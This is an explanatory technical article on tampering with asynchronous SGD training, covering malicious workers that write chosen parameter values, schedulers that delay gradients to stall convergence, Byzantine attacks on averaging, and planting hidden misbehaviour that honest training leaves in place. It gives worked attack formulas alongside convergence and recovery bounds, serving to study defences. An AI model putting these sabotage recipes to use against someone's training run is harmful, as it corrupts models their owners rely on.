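# Malicious updates in asynchronous parallel SGD

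## Asynchronous SGD and the ways to tamper with it

Asynchronous stochastic gradient descent (asynchronous SGD) trains a machine-learning model on many processors at once. These processors, called workers, all update a single shared copy of the model without waiting for each other. This saves time but leaves room for sabotage, because each update enters the shared model whenever it is ready, often without being checked. An attacker who controls a worker can send a harmful update, and one who controls the machines can delay an honest update until it does harm.

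A model, for these purposes, is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written x. A loss function measures how badly the model does on the training examples, and the gradient g of that loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Plain SGD estimates g from a minibatch, a small random set of training examples, and steps the other way:

x ← x − α · g

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual practice of starting with a large α and cutting it, for instance tenfold, after a fixed number of passes through the data, so that late steps only fine-tune the model. A step can therefore do damage if g is bad or if α is too large for that stage of training.

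### The cost of waiting

The obvious way to spread SGD over n workers is to give them all the same x, wait for all n gradients, average them and take one step. This is synchronous SGD, which is mathematically plain SGD with a bigger minibatch and runs at the speed of the slowest worker. Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, measure the slowdown in steps. In a given stretch of time, synchronous SGD takes as many steps as the slowest worker finishes gradients, while asynchronous SGD takes one step for every gradient that any worker finishes. Suppose three workers need one second per gradient and a fourth needs four. In a minute, synchronous SGD computes 60 gradients and takes 15 steps, while asynchronous SGD computes 195 gradients and takes a step for each, because the fast workers don't wait for the slow one.

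Real clusters lose time to slow workers. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, took records of 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast each job would have run if every worker had kept pace. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst-hit jobs wasted 45% of their allocated resources. Uneven splits of the model, uneven text lengths and pauses while the software cleaned up its memory were more common causes than faulty hardware, which explained little of the slowdown. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) reports training delays of 32% and GPU waste of 24% even on identical GPUs, and attributes them to imbalances in processor and network use.

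In asynchronous SGD, workers don't wait for each other. When a worker finishes a gradient, the algorithm immediately takes a step with it, and the worker fetches the current parameters and starts again. The drawback is that each step leaves the other workers computing with slightly outdated parameters.

Researchers still disagree about how much asynchrony helps. Mishchenko and colleagues proved that asynchronous SGD has the same guarantee per gradient as synchronous SGD, so the extra gradients are pure gain. But *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) calls the theory incomplete and finds that in many cases asynchronous methods have no advantage over synchronous ones, even under idealised conditions. Lin and colleagues add that people training large language models have mostly avoided the method because of concerns about accuracy. It has been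 more popular in reinforcement learning and in federated learning, where phones or other outside devices train a shared model on data that never leaves them.

### The loop of one lock-free thread

The best-known version runs on one machine, with several threads sharing its memory. The cautious design puts a lock on the parameters, so that only one thread at a time can touch them. Niu, Recht and colleagues (2011), in *HOGWILD!*, threw the locks out. Each of their threads repeats a short loop:

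1. Draw a training example, or a minibatch, at random.
2. Read from shared memory the parameters that the example involves.
3. Compute the gradient at those values.
4. Add −α times the gradient to the shared parameters, one component at a time.

Some versions swap the first two steps, reading the parameters before drawing the minibatch. Leblond, Pedregosa and Lacoste-Julien (2018) do this in *Improved Asynchronous Parallel Optimization Analysis for Stochastic Incremental Methods* because their proof needs the read and the draw to be independent. The order makes little difference to honest training, but it may matter a great deal if an attacker can freeze a thread between two steps. If the draw comes first, the attacker can find out what is in the minibatch and then choose which version of the parameters the thread will read.

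Step 4 depends on an atomic add, a hardware operation that adds to a stored number in one indivisible step. If two threads add to the same parameter at the same moment, both additions count. But nothing protects the list of parameters as a whole, so a thread can read some components from before another thread's update and some from after it. *Advances in Asynchronous Parallel and Distributed Optimization* (Assran, Aytekin and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where two threads write to the vector (0, 0, 0) while a third reads it. The third thread reads (0, 0, 3), a vector that was never in memory.

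On ten cores, Niu and colleagues trained a text classifier in 9.5 seconds, compared with 61.8 seconds for a scheme in which the threads took turns, with the same test error. On the Netflix film-rating data, the times were 301 and 2,569 seconds. But step 4 doesn't check the updates, so a thread with write access can add any numbers.

### Parameter servers and buffers

Separate machines share no memory, so one or more of them, called the parameter server, must hold x for the rest. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado et al., 2012) describes Downpour SGD, a Google system for training networks with billions of parameters. In Downpour SGD, a worker fetches a fresh copy of x from the server, computes a gradient on one minibatch and sends the gradient back. The server applies it to the current x, which other workers may have changed since the copy was made. If one worker machine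 fails, the others continue.

The server consists of many machines, each of which stores and updates a slice of the parameters. Dean and colleagues point out that because these machines run independently, two slices may at a given moment have gone through different numbers of updates, or the same updates in a different order. Mixed-up reads can therefore happen with a parameter server as well as with lock-free memory. Unlike lock-free memory, a parameter server has a place where somebody could inspect an update before it enters the model.

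Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) use a buffered server in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*. The server collects K updates from whichever devices finish first, averages them and then changes the model. The researchers found that K = 10 worked well across their benchmarks without tuning. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) notes that plain asynchronous SGD is the special case where K = 1.

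Nguyen and colleagues wanted the buffer partly for privacy. Once it holds K updates, a cryptographic protocol or secure hardware can reveal their total to the server while hiding each one. A buffer can also help with security because it lets the server compare several updates with one another, which it can't do if it applies each update on arrival. But the server can't compare them if it sees only their total.

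### Staleness

The staleness τ of an update is the number of updates applied to the model between a worker's reading of it and the application of that worker's own update. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning*, measure it with a counter that goes up by one at every change to the model. A worker reads version j, its gradient arrives when the server is at version i, and τ = i − j. The update rule becomes:

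new x = current x − α · g(x as it stood τ updates ago)

With τ = 0 this is plain SGD. Two threads are enough to produce a stale update:

| Moment | Thread A | Thread B | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads x₀ | | x₀ |
| 2 | computes | reads x₀ | x₀ |
| 3 | adds its update | computes | x₁ = x₀ − α · g_A(x₀) |
| 4 | | adds its update | x₂ = x₁ − α · g_B(x₀) |

Thread A's update has staleness 0. Thread B's has staleness 1 because it was computed from x₀ but applied to x₁.

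An outdated gradient does more harm when the learning rate α is large. Suppose a model has one parameter x, which starts at 10, and the loss is x²/2, so the gradient is x and the best value is 0. With α = 0.1, two ordinary steps go from 10 to 9 to 8.1, while the two threads in the table go from 10 to 9 to 8, a negligible difference. With α = 0.8, ordinary steps go from 10 to 2 to 0.4, but the two threads go from 10 to 2 to −6, because B still subtracts the 8 it computed at x = 10 after the other thread has already moved the model to 2.

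A buffer lowers the count because the model changes less often. Nguyen and colleagues show that if τ is bounded without a buffer, a buffer of size K divides that bound by K, rounded up. Zhang and colleagues' measurements with 30 workers fit this. Average staleness was close to 30 with no buffer, close to 15 when the server waited for two gradients per update, and never above 2 when it waited for 30.

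### Why training usually converges anyway

Asynchronous training has problems even when every participant is honest. Zhang and colleagues observe that, for the same number of updates, it tends to produce a much worse model than synchronous training, and they compensate by dividing the learning rate by the staleness. Still, asynchronous training generally works. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that there was little theory behind it for neural networks, but they used it with great success.

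This is mostly because delays are short. Workers on similar hardware run at similar speeds, so while one computes a gradient, each of the others finishes about one. In the 30-worker test, the chance of staleness above 60 was less than one in ten thousand.

An occasional huge delay need not matter. Mishchenko and colleagues consider one worker that needs a microsecond per gradient and another that needs a second. The slow worker's updates arrive a million versions late, but they make up only one in a million updates. The proof compares the real model with an imaginary one that receives each gradient at the instant a worker starts on it. The two models differ by exactly the gradients that the other n − 1 workers have under way, however long those take. This gap stays small if no single gradient can be very large, but a malicious worker can send gradients of any size.

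Sparsity also helps. In text classification or film recommendation, each example involves only a few of the parameters, so two threads rarely touch the same ones. The results that Assran and colleagues survey quantify this for smooth, strongly convex problems, meaning those with a single well-defined minimum. Let Δ be the share of training examples that involve the most frequently used parameter. Delay does almost no harm as long as the largest τ is no more than about 1/√Δ. If that parameter appears in one example in 400, the limit is a staleness of around 20. If it appears in every example, Δ is 1 and the limit falls to about 1. Neural networks are usually close to this second case because nearly every update changes nearly every parameter, so they have to rely on short delays and small steps.

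The least visible assumption is that a gradient's delay doesn't depend on its content. Leblond and colleagues show how easily this fails. Two cores each pick one of two loss terms by a fair coin toss. The first term involves one variable and is quick to compute, while the second involves a million and is slow. The first update to reach memory comes from the quick term whenever either core has drawn it, which happens in three cases out of four. Many convergence proofs had implicitly assumed that no such dependence exists. Leblond and colleagues repaired the proofs by numbering each update when a core reads the parameters instead of when it writes. The dependence in this example arises from a difference in speed alone, and in honest training the slow gradients all arrive eventually. But someone who can see what each thread has drawn, and then choose which thread runs next, can deliberately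 create a much stronger link between content and delay.

### Two attackers

A **malicious worker** can send any values as its updates, whether or not they resemble a gradient, and can choose when to send them. Researchers call such a worker Byzantine, and the standard assumption is that at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. The natural setting is a system that accepts updates from machines its operator does not own. The attacker ordinarily has no control over the honest workers, whose updates keep moving the model back towards a good solution.

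A **malicious scheduler** controls only timing. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a customer who trains a model on a rented cloud machine. The customer does not trust the cloud provider, so the training runs inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. The provider can't read or alter the parameters, and a check at the start confirms that the code and data are correct. But the operating system still decides when each thread runs. It can pause a thread that has finished its gradient and wake it much later, when the gradient no longer fits the model, even though every update still comes from unaltered code and data.

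The limit of f bad workers barely constrains an attacker who controls the scheduler, since they can pause any or all threads for as long as they like. But the attacker can only use gradients that honest threads happen to produce. To pick the useful ones, they must learn something about the gradients' contents from outside the enclave, for example by watching which parts of memory a thread reads.

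Both attackers differ from someone who alters the training data, which is what "poisoning" usually means. A data poisoner plants bad examples and lets honest workers compute correct gradients from them. This works just as well in synchronous training. The enclave's check stops it if the data was clean when the customer sent it. A malicious worker can send the gradient that the bad examples would have produced, so it can do everything a data poisoner with the same share of the data can do. It can also do a good deal more. A malicious scheduler never touches the data, so inspecting the data will not expose the attack.

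### Two goals

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier work on spam filters. An *indiscriminate* attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, and the attacker does not care which mistakes the model makes. A *focused* attack also pushes the model towards an output the attacker chooses. For example, it might make a filter label spam as legitimate mail without making it label legitimate mail as spam. Only slowing training down is a lesser aim, because the owner can keep training until the model is good.

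An indiscriminate attack is easier than a focused one because almost any large step away from a good solution will do. A focused attack needs steps in a consistent direction, which the scheduler has to find among honest gradients. Detecting the two attacks also takes different measurements. CIFAR-10, the image set that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used, has ten equally common labels, so an untampered model gives each label about 10% of the time. Overall accuracy shows how much general damage an attack has done, and the rise of the chosen label above 10% shows how far the attacker has steered the model.

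## What a corrupted write does to shared parameters

The damage from a corrupted write depends on whether the hardware adds the value to the stored parameter or overwrites the parameter with it, and on how much training with uncorrupted updates follows.

### Adding and overwriting

Suppose a shared parameter holds 5 and two threads have both read it. Thread A wants to subtract 1 and thread B wants to subtract 2. With atomic adds, the hardware applies each change to the parameter's current value, so the parameter ends at 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 whichever thread goes first. With plain overwriting, each thread computes a new value from the 5 it read and stores the result. A stores 4 and B stores 3, so the parameter keeps whichever value arrives last and the other thread's update is lost.

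GPUs can do an atomic add in a single instruction. Niu and colleagues note that on an ordinary processor, a programmer can build one from compare-and-exchange, which stores a new value only if the old one hasn't changed in the meantime. If B has already turned the 5 into a 3, A's attempt to store 4 fails, so A starts again from 3 and stores 2. This works for one parameter at a time, but changing many as a single unit would still require a lock.

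Losing one update out of thousands hardly matters, but a slow thread that overwrites can destroy far more than one. Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, warn that a delayed thread could "completely obliterate all progress" by writing back the entire model. The loss f(x) = x²/2 from the previous section shows the size of the effect. Each honest step on it multiplies x by (1 − α). Let α = 0.1 and let x start at 10. Thread A reads the 10 and stalls. Thread B takes 44 steps and brings x just below 0.1. Then A wakes up with its old gradient of 10, which calls for a change of −1:

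- With an atomic add, x goes to about −0.9, and another 21 honest steps bring it back to within 0.1 of the minimum.
- With overwriting, A stores 10 − 1 = 9, and all of B's work is gone.

This is why convergence proofs for lock-free SGD usually assume atomic adds. Mania, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Perturbed Iterate Analysis for Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization*, assume that every write eventually reaches memory and takes effect. *Accelerating Perturbed Stochastic Iterates in Asynchronous Lock-Free Optimization* (2021) calls the same requirement critical to its analysis. Leblond and colleagues also ran their algorithm without compare-and-exchange and found that, in practice, they needed it to reach high accuracy.

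Zhao, Zhang and Li (2017) proved in *Lock-Free Optimization for Non-Convex Problems* that Hogwild!, the lock-free method of Niu and colleagues, converges even if threads sometimes overwrite each other's updates. *PASSCoDe* (2015) finds that a related algorithm also converges without locks or atomic operations, but to the exact solution of a slightly different problem.

Neither result gives much assurance against an attacker. Zhao and colleagues assume that every component of an update has some minimum chance of surviving, and that its survival doesn't depend on which training example the thread drew. They consider this reasonable because the hardware largely determines which writes collide, but that reason no longer holds if an attacker chooses the collisions.

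### How far one write can reach

Atomic adds keep honest threads from erasing each other's work. They put no limit on how much a thread may add. A malicious thread that wants the model to equal some target, such as the parameters of a model it prepared elsewhere, reads the current parameters and adds the difference:

target − x_read

If nobody else writes in between, the model lands exactly on the target. Otherwise, suppose s honest updates with gradients g₁ to g_s arrive between the read and the add. They have already moved the model to x_read − α(g₁ + … + g_s), so the result is:

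x_read − α(g₁ + … + g_s) + (target − x_read) = target − α(g₁ + … + g_s)

The attacker misses its target by exactly the sum of the honest updates applied between its read and its write. If there are s such updates, the learning rate is α, and no honest gradient is longer than G, the miss is at most α · s · G. With α = 0.01, G = 1 and 30 honest updates, that is 0.3, regardless of how far away the target was. The actual miss is usually smaller because honest gradients don't all point the same way. When the owner cuts the learning rate tenfold late in training, the limit falls to 0.03, so the attack becomes more accurate.

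Convergence proofs commonly assume a bound like G. Mania and colleagues use one to show that stale honest updates can't move the model far. The same kind of bound also limits how far honest updates can move the model from where an attacker has just put it.

With lock-free reads, an honest update may reach some components before the malicious thread reads them and others afterwards. Only the components updated after the read add to the miss, so the bound still holds as long as s includes every update that the thread missed at least in part.

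With a parameter server, the worker sends a gradient and the server multiplies it by −α. The malicious worker therefore sends (x_read − target)/α, which can be very large when α is small. The worker needs only a rough estimate of α. If its estimate is 10% too high, the update moves the parameters about 91% of the way to the target, and the worker can then fetch the new parameters and send a correction.

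A thread with direct access to memory can even more simply store the target over the old values. Honest code uses atomic addition by convention, but memory that accepts an atomic add from a thread will ordinarily accept a plain store too.

### The same attack on synchronous averaging

Synchronous training is just as exposed if the server simply averages what it receives. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, consider any server that combines the workers' vectors V₁ to V_n in a fixed linear way, giving worker i a non-zero weight λᵢ. They prove that a single malicious worker can make the result equal any vector U. If that worker is number n, it sends:

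V_n = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λ_{n−1}V_{n−1}) / λ_n

The subtracted terms cancel the other workers' contributions, and dividing by λ_n cancels the attacker's own weight. For a plain average, every weight is 1/n, so the attacker sends n · U minus the sum of the other vectors. Suppose three honest workers send 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and the attacker wants the average to be −5. It sends 4 × (−5) − 3 = −23, and the average is (3 − 23)/4 = −5. The server could prevent this by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but it would first have to identify the attacker.

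The formula contains the other workers' vectors, which Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows. A real attacker may have to guess their sum, but the guess needn't be good because the server divides any error in it by n. An attacker who doesn't guess can send n · U, and the average then differs from U by less than G, the length of the longest honest gradient. After multiplication by the learning rate α, the model ends up less than α · G from the attacker's target.

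Asynchrony therefore doesn't let a single malicious update move the parameters any further. A server that applies each update on arrival is the n = 1 case of Blanchard and colleagues' result, so the attacker has no other vectors to cancel. The attacker has to allow for honest updates that are applied between its read and its write, but doesn't have to predict what the other workers will send in the same round.

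### What the order of writes changes

Subtraction works in any order: 5 − 1 − 2 equals 5 − 2 − 1. Mania and colleagues use this to describe the contents of memory after T updates, all made with atomic adds:

x_T = x₀ − α · g₀ − α · g₁ − … − α · g_{T−1}

Once updates have been computed, the order in which they reach memory doesn't affect their sum, apart from tiny rounding differences. A corrupted update is one more term in that sum, and reordering the terms doesn't change its size.

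But the terms depend on timing, because each thread computes its gradient from whatever parameter values it has read. An honest thread's gradient works against the damage only if the thread read the model after the attack; otherwise, the gradient is the same as it would have been without the attack.

Suppose that x²/2 is again the loss, α is 0.1 and the model already sits at its minimum of 0. A malicious thread pushes it to 10, either by adding 10 or by storing 10, while an honest thread takes one step at around the same time. Three orders are possible:

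| Order of events | Result with atomic adds | Result with overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Honest read, honest write, malicious write | 10 | 10 |
| Honest read, malicious write, honest write | 10 | 0 |
| Malicious write, honest read, honest write | 9 | 9 |

With atomic adds, the order of the two writes doesn't matter, and the result changes only if the honest thread reads after the attack. With overwriting, the last write sets the final value. If the honest thread read 0 before the attack and writes after it, it stores 0 and accidentally erases the attack.

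Overwriting can also hurt the attacker, because an honest thread's write can erase a malicious update. Atomic adds preserve every update, including the malicious ones. Compare-and-exchange even protects a value that the attacker stored directly. If the attacker changes the value after an honest thread reads it, the honest thread's exchange fails, and the thread retries by adding its small step to the attacker's value.

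With some parameter servers, the order of updates does matter. If the server divides the learning rate by the staleness, as Zhang and colleagues do, an update that arrives later counts for less, so changing the order of the updates changes their sum.

### How long the damage lasts

Honest training after an attack tends to repair it. On x²/2, k honest steps shrink a push of size p to:

(1 − α)ᵏ · p

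With a learning rate of α = 0.1, a push of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 steps. With α = 0.01, it takes 459 steps. A lower learning rate late in training therefore helps the attacker, because the push leaves the parameters closer to the attacker's target and honest workers take longer to undo it.

If the push is the last write before the owner saves the model, the full 10 stays because no honest step follows. An attacker who strikes once, at a random moment in a run of 10,000 steps, has less than a 1% chance of landing in the last 44. An attacker who knows when the run ends can wait until then, and one who can write often can repeat the push until it lands in those steps. Gradients already being computed when the push lands do nothing to correct it, so repair also starts late.

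Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, worked out a general limit on the cost of such damage. They studied training methods in which each step multiplies the distance to the best solution by at most c, a number below 1, and allowed any change to the parameters, including one that an adversary picks. If the model starts at distance D and suffers a push of size p at step k, the number of extra steps it needs is at most:

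log(1 + p / (cᵏ · D)) / log(1/c)

In the running example, c is 0.9 and D is 10. A push of 10 before the first step adds at most 7 extra steps. The same push adds about 44 extra steps if it comes after 44 steps, and about 100 if it comes after 100. The later push does no more damage to the parameters, but it undoes more completed work. Plain SGD doesn't quite satisfy the condition on c, since noisy minibatches slow it down near the solution. Qiao and colleagues expect it to recover too, but more slowly, if the push isn't too large.

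One test of the limit used a simple classifier for handwritten digits, with a single push to the parameters at step 50 of a run that would otherwise take about 100 steps. Pushes in random directions usually added few steps, far fewer than the limit allowed. Pushes directly away from the solution added nearly as many as it allowed. A model that tolerates random hardware faults may therefore still be easy to sabotage, because an attacker chooses the direction of the push.

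Sparsity keeps honest threads from colliding, but it also slows the repair, because honest steps correct a parameter only when a training example involves it. If only one example in a thousand involves the corrupted parameter, the 44 corrective steps are spread over about 44,000 steps of ordinary training, so the corrupted value can persist for most of a run. A parameter that no example involves never recovers unless some general penalty on large values shrinks it.

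### Why a neural network may not recover

The recovery guarantee requires a single solution that every honest step approaches. A neural network's loss typically has many valleys, and a push can move the model from one to another. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies only when the push is too small to do this.

A corrupted write can move the parameters so far that honest updates take them to a different minimum. For example, the loss f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1, and its gradient is x³ − x. Suppose the model has settled at 1 and an attacker subtracts 1.5, which puts it at −0.5. The gradient there is 0.375, so the next honest step lowers x towards −1, and later steps continue in that direction. The two minima in this example are equally good, but in a real network the new one may be much worse, and honest workers will still move the model towards it.

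The proof by Zhao and colleagues covers losses with many local minima, but it shows only that the gradients become small on average, which can also happen at a poor local minimum.

An attacker can also choose a target that honest gradients don't counteract, since honest training corrects only what raises the loss on honest examples. If the target model handles ordinary inputs well and misbehaves only on an unusual input that never appears in training, the honest gradients at that target are close to zero, so the misbehaviour may last even if the attack came early in the run. For a focused attack, this is more useful than a large push in a harmful direction, which the owner would see in the loss.

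In a crude attack, a malicious thread writes NaN, the value that computers use for an undefined result. Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so no later update can repair that parameter. Honest workers that use the parameter will usually compute NaN gradients and spread NaN to the rest of the model. This ruins the run quickly, but any owner who checks the loss will notice.

Networks can still recover from a good deal of damage. In experiments on models that included a small image-recognition network, Qiao and colleagues reset up to three quarters of a model, chosen at random, to values saved earlier, then counted the extra training steps needed. But restoring a model's own earlier values is far milder than writing in values that an attacker picks.

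### How PyTorch performs its writes

PyTorch supports Hogwild!-style training on one machine. The example in its guide *Multiprocessing best practices* (2026) puts the model in shared memory and starts four processes. Each process computes its own gradients and calls the optimiser, which changes the shared parameters directly. The example uses no lock, and the guide doesn't mention atomic adds.

One line in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.sgd* performs the write, adding −α times the gradient to each block of parameters in place. PyTorch also has versions of this step that group blocks together, but its documentation describes the grouped version as the default only when all the parameters are on Nvidia GPUs. On a CPU, the default is a simple loop that updates one block at a time.

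An in-place add may not be atomic. The processor may load the current value, add to it and store the result, and another process can write between the load and the store. A PyTorch user tested this in a forum thread called *Model update with "share_memory" need lock protection*. One process added 1 to a shared weight a thousand times while another subtracted 1 a thousand times, so the weight should have returned to 0. Over a hundred repeats, it always did with a lock around the update but sometimes didn't without one, which means some updates were lost.

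That test used PyTorch 1.4.0, from 2020. The optimiser code still has the same form, and the current guide includes no guarantee of protection, so it's safest to assume that updates can still go missing. PyTorch's developers do use atomic instructions elsewhere, to protect the counter that records how many processes are using a block of shared memory, according to their *Multiprocessing Technical Notes*.

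In *Questions about using shared models*, another forum thread, a respondent concedes that optimisers without locks can "step on each other", but defends the practice by citing the Hogwild! result for sparse updates. This defence is weak for neural networks because their updates are mostly dense. Niu and colleagues also assumed atomic adds. A better argument is that each collision does little harm. An in-place add loads the parameters just before changing them, so a process that stalls while computing its gradient doesn't write back an old copy of the model. It can erase other changes only if it stalls between a load and a store, and then only changes to the few numbers it was updating at that moment.

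The whole model could still be overwritten in a different design. PyTorch's guide also covers training in which processes synchronise only occasionally, by sending each other a full set of parameters. If a program loads an old set over the shared model, it erases every update made since that set was copied, the kind of loss Alistarh and colleagues warn about.

### Who can make such a write

A hostile thread inside the training process can usually change any of that process's memory. It can alter the training data, the learning rate or the other threads' gradients, and it can replace the finished model just before the owner saves it. Making the training synchronous wouldn't stop any of this. Defending against an attacker with that much access is a general computer-security problem that has little to do with SGD.

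Asynchronous writes are a distinct risk when a contributor can change only the parameters. Examples are a remote worker that sends updates to a parameter server and a separate PyTorch process, if the operating system keeps that process out of the others' private memory. PyTorch processes share the parameters, but gradients created after sharing stay private to each process. A malicious process can then affect the honest ones only through the model, but the calculations above show that this may be enough to set the parameters to almost any values.

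Because nothing checks updates in lock-free shared memory, other threads can read a corrupted value as soon as it is written. Even if a monitoring program scans the parameters every second, honest threads may compute gradients from the corrupted values and apply them to the model between scans.

A lock stops other threads from interrupting a write, but it doesn't prevent a corrupted write, because a malicious thread can take the lock like any other. Schemes such as the one in *Consistent Lock-free Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Fast and Stable Convergence* (2021) let threads work with consistent copies of the model without using locks. This keeps threads from reading a partly updated model, but every thread still gets a copy of whatever the attacker wrote.

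The operator of a parameter server can refuse plain stores, limit the size of updates or reject them, but cannot apply any of these checks once a contributor can write to the memory directly.

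## How far delay alone can set training back

A malicious scheduler can slow training without changing any updates, and with enough threads it can stop the model from converging. The damage depends on the learning rate, the number of threads, and whether the scheduler delays one gradient or many.

### A scheduler that sees everything

Alistarh and colleagues studied worst-case timing by letting an adversary control it. In their model, n threads share the parameters in memory, read them one component at a time and change them with atomic adds. The adversary is a scheduler that decides which thread takes the next step and can permanently stop up to n − 1 threads. It knows the algorithm and sees every random choice as soon as a thread makes it, including which training examples the thread has drawn, but it controls only timing.

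This scheduler has more information than a real cloud provider, which has to guess what is happening inside an enclave. A guarantee that holds against the scheduler therefore also holds against the provider.

In this model, a gradient's delay is the number of other iterations that overlap with the one that produces it. The largest delay in a run, τ_max, is close to the largest staleness. The scheduler can make τ_max arbitrarily large, but the average delay never exceeds 2n.

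### One gradient saved from the start

The simplest attack needs two threads and hardly any of the scheduler's knowledge. The loss is x²/2 again, so the gradient is x. Threads A and B both read the starting value x₀ and compute the gradient x₀. The scheduler pauses B and lets A take τ steps, each of which multiplies x by (1 − α):

x_τ = (1 − α)^τ · x₀

Then B wakes up and subtracts α · x₀:

x_{τ+1} = ((1 − α)^τ − α) · x₀

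If A has run for long enough, the first term is almost zero and the model ends up near −α · x₀, however much training A has done. More precisely, once (1 − α)^τ is at most α/2, the model ends at least α/2 · |x₀| from the minimum. Undisturbed training gets that close in log(α/2) / log(1 − α) steps, so the attack slows training by a factor of at least:

τ · log(1 − α) / log(α/2)

For a fixed α, this grows in proportion to the delay.

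Let x₀ = 1 and α = 0.1, with no noise. After 290 honest steps, x is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. B's saved gradient is still 1, so B subtracts 0.1 and x goes to about −0.1. Undisturbed training would have come that close to the minimum in 22 steps instead of 291. The scheduler can then repeat the process from the new position. After ten rounds, or 2,910 updates, the model is about 10⁻¹⁰ from the minimum, a distance that undisturbed training reaches in 219 steps. Training still converges, but about 13 times more slowly.

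The scheduler has to wait long enough before waking B, because a shorter delay can help training. If it wakes B after 22 steps, x lands at −0.0015, almost exactly at the minimum. The old gradient still points the right way then, and it is larger than a fresh one. In this example, B's update helps more than a fresh one for delays of up to 27 steps.

Noise can also hide the damage. Alistarh and colleagues include noise with standard deviation σ in each gradient. With α = 0.1, undisturbed training then keeps fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23σ. If σ is 1, this is larger than the setback of 0.1.

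### A slowdown that grows with the square root

Alistarh and colleagues also proved that if α is small enough, the slowdown grows at most with √(τ_max · n), whereas earlier limits for this kind of training mostly grew with τ_max itself. With n = 8 threads and τ_max = 20,000, the square root is 400.

Few updates can be very late at once, because a thread that is waiting to apply one gradient can't compute another. The proof divides the run into stretches in which K · n iterations start, where n is the number of threads and K is chosen later. It counts an iteration as late if more than K · n others start while it is in progress. No thread can finish two late iterations in one stretch, because the second would start and finish inside that stretch, which is too short for it to be late. So at most n late iterations finish per stretch.

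The next step is to count how many later gradients can miss a given update because their threads read the parameters too early. The next K · n gradients might all miss it. After that, only late ones can, at most n per stretch, and after τ_max iterations none can. The total is at most:

K · n + τ_max / K

This is smallest when K = √(τ_max / n), where it equals 2√(τ_max · n). With eight threads and a τ_max of 20,000, K is 50 and each stretch has 400 iterations, so at most 400 + 400 = 800 later gradients can miss any one update.

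The proof turns this count into a limit on training time by adapting a method from *Taming the Wild* (De Sa, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). That method gives each run a score that never rises on average in ordinary SGD, but must be at least T if the model goes T steps without getting close to the solution. If the score starts at W₀, the chance of T unsuccessful steps is therefore at most W₀/T. Stale reads raise that chance by an amount that depends on how many gradients are computed without each update. *Taming the Wild* assumed random delays and updates that each change a single parameter, and its limit grew in proportion to the expected delay.

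In the version by Alistarh and colleagues, the number of steps needed for a given chance of success is proportional to:

G² + 4 · √ε · L · G · √(τ_max · n · d)

G is an upper bound on the typical length of a gradient, L measures how fast gradients change as the parameters move, and d is the number of parameters. Training succeeds when it comes within √ε of the solution. Without delays, only G² remains.

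The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The factor √d is about 32,000 for a network with a billion parameters, so the guarantee is very weak unless each gradient involves only a few parameters. The owner must also know τ_max in advance to choose α, but an operating system can pause a thread for the whole run. Even if τ_max is as large as the number of steps T, the bound on the slowdown grows only like √T, so a long enough run still succeeds with high probability. A bound proportional to τ_max would grow as fast as the run and guarantee nothing.

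### Why the two results don't conflict

The lower bound is proved by fixing the learning rate and then choosing a delay long enough to set training back, while the upper bound holds for a given delay if the learning rate is small enough for that delay.

With α = 0.1, the lower bound applies from a delay of 29. If the owner expects a delay of 290 with two threads, starts at x = 1 and wants to get within 0.1 of the minimum, the learning rate formula from Alistarh and colleagues allows an α of about 0.0009. A saved gradient of 1 would then move the model by only 0.0009, and the scheduler would have to hold it for more than 8,000 steps before the lower bound applied. But even without an attack, training at this rate needs about 2,450 steps to get within 0.1 of the minimum, compared with 22 at α = 0.1.

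The results also measure success differently. The upper bound counts a run as successful once the model enters the target region, even if a late gradient then pushes it out, so the run that reached 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and then jumped to −0.1 counts as a success. To guarantee a good final model, Alistarh and colleagues use a variant that halves the learning rate in stages and discards gradients left over from an earlier stage.

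### Delaying every gradient

When one gradient is late, the punctual ones repair the damage. If every gradient is late by τ updates, there are no punctual ones, and the model follows this rule:

x_{t+1} = x_t − α · x_{t−τ}

To see when this settles down, suppose that x is multiplied by some number z at each step. Substituting this into the rule gives:

z^{τ+1} − z^τ + α = 0

*A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) uses this polynomial to study fixed delays. The polynomial's roots can be complex, which corresponds to oscillations. Training is stable if every root has an absolute value below 1.

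At the edge of stability, one solution has an absolute value of exactly 1, so z = e^{iθ} for some angle θ. The equation then becomes α = e^{iτθ}(1 − e^{iθ}). The right-hand side has length 2 · sin(θ/2) and angle (τ + ½)θ − π/2. Since α is a positive real number, that angle must be zero, which first happens at θ = π/(2τ + 1). Training is therefore stable only if:

α < 2 · sin(π / (2(2τ + 1)))

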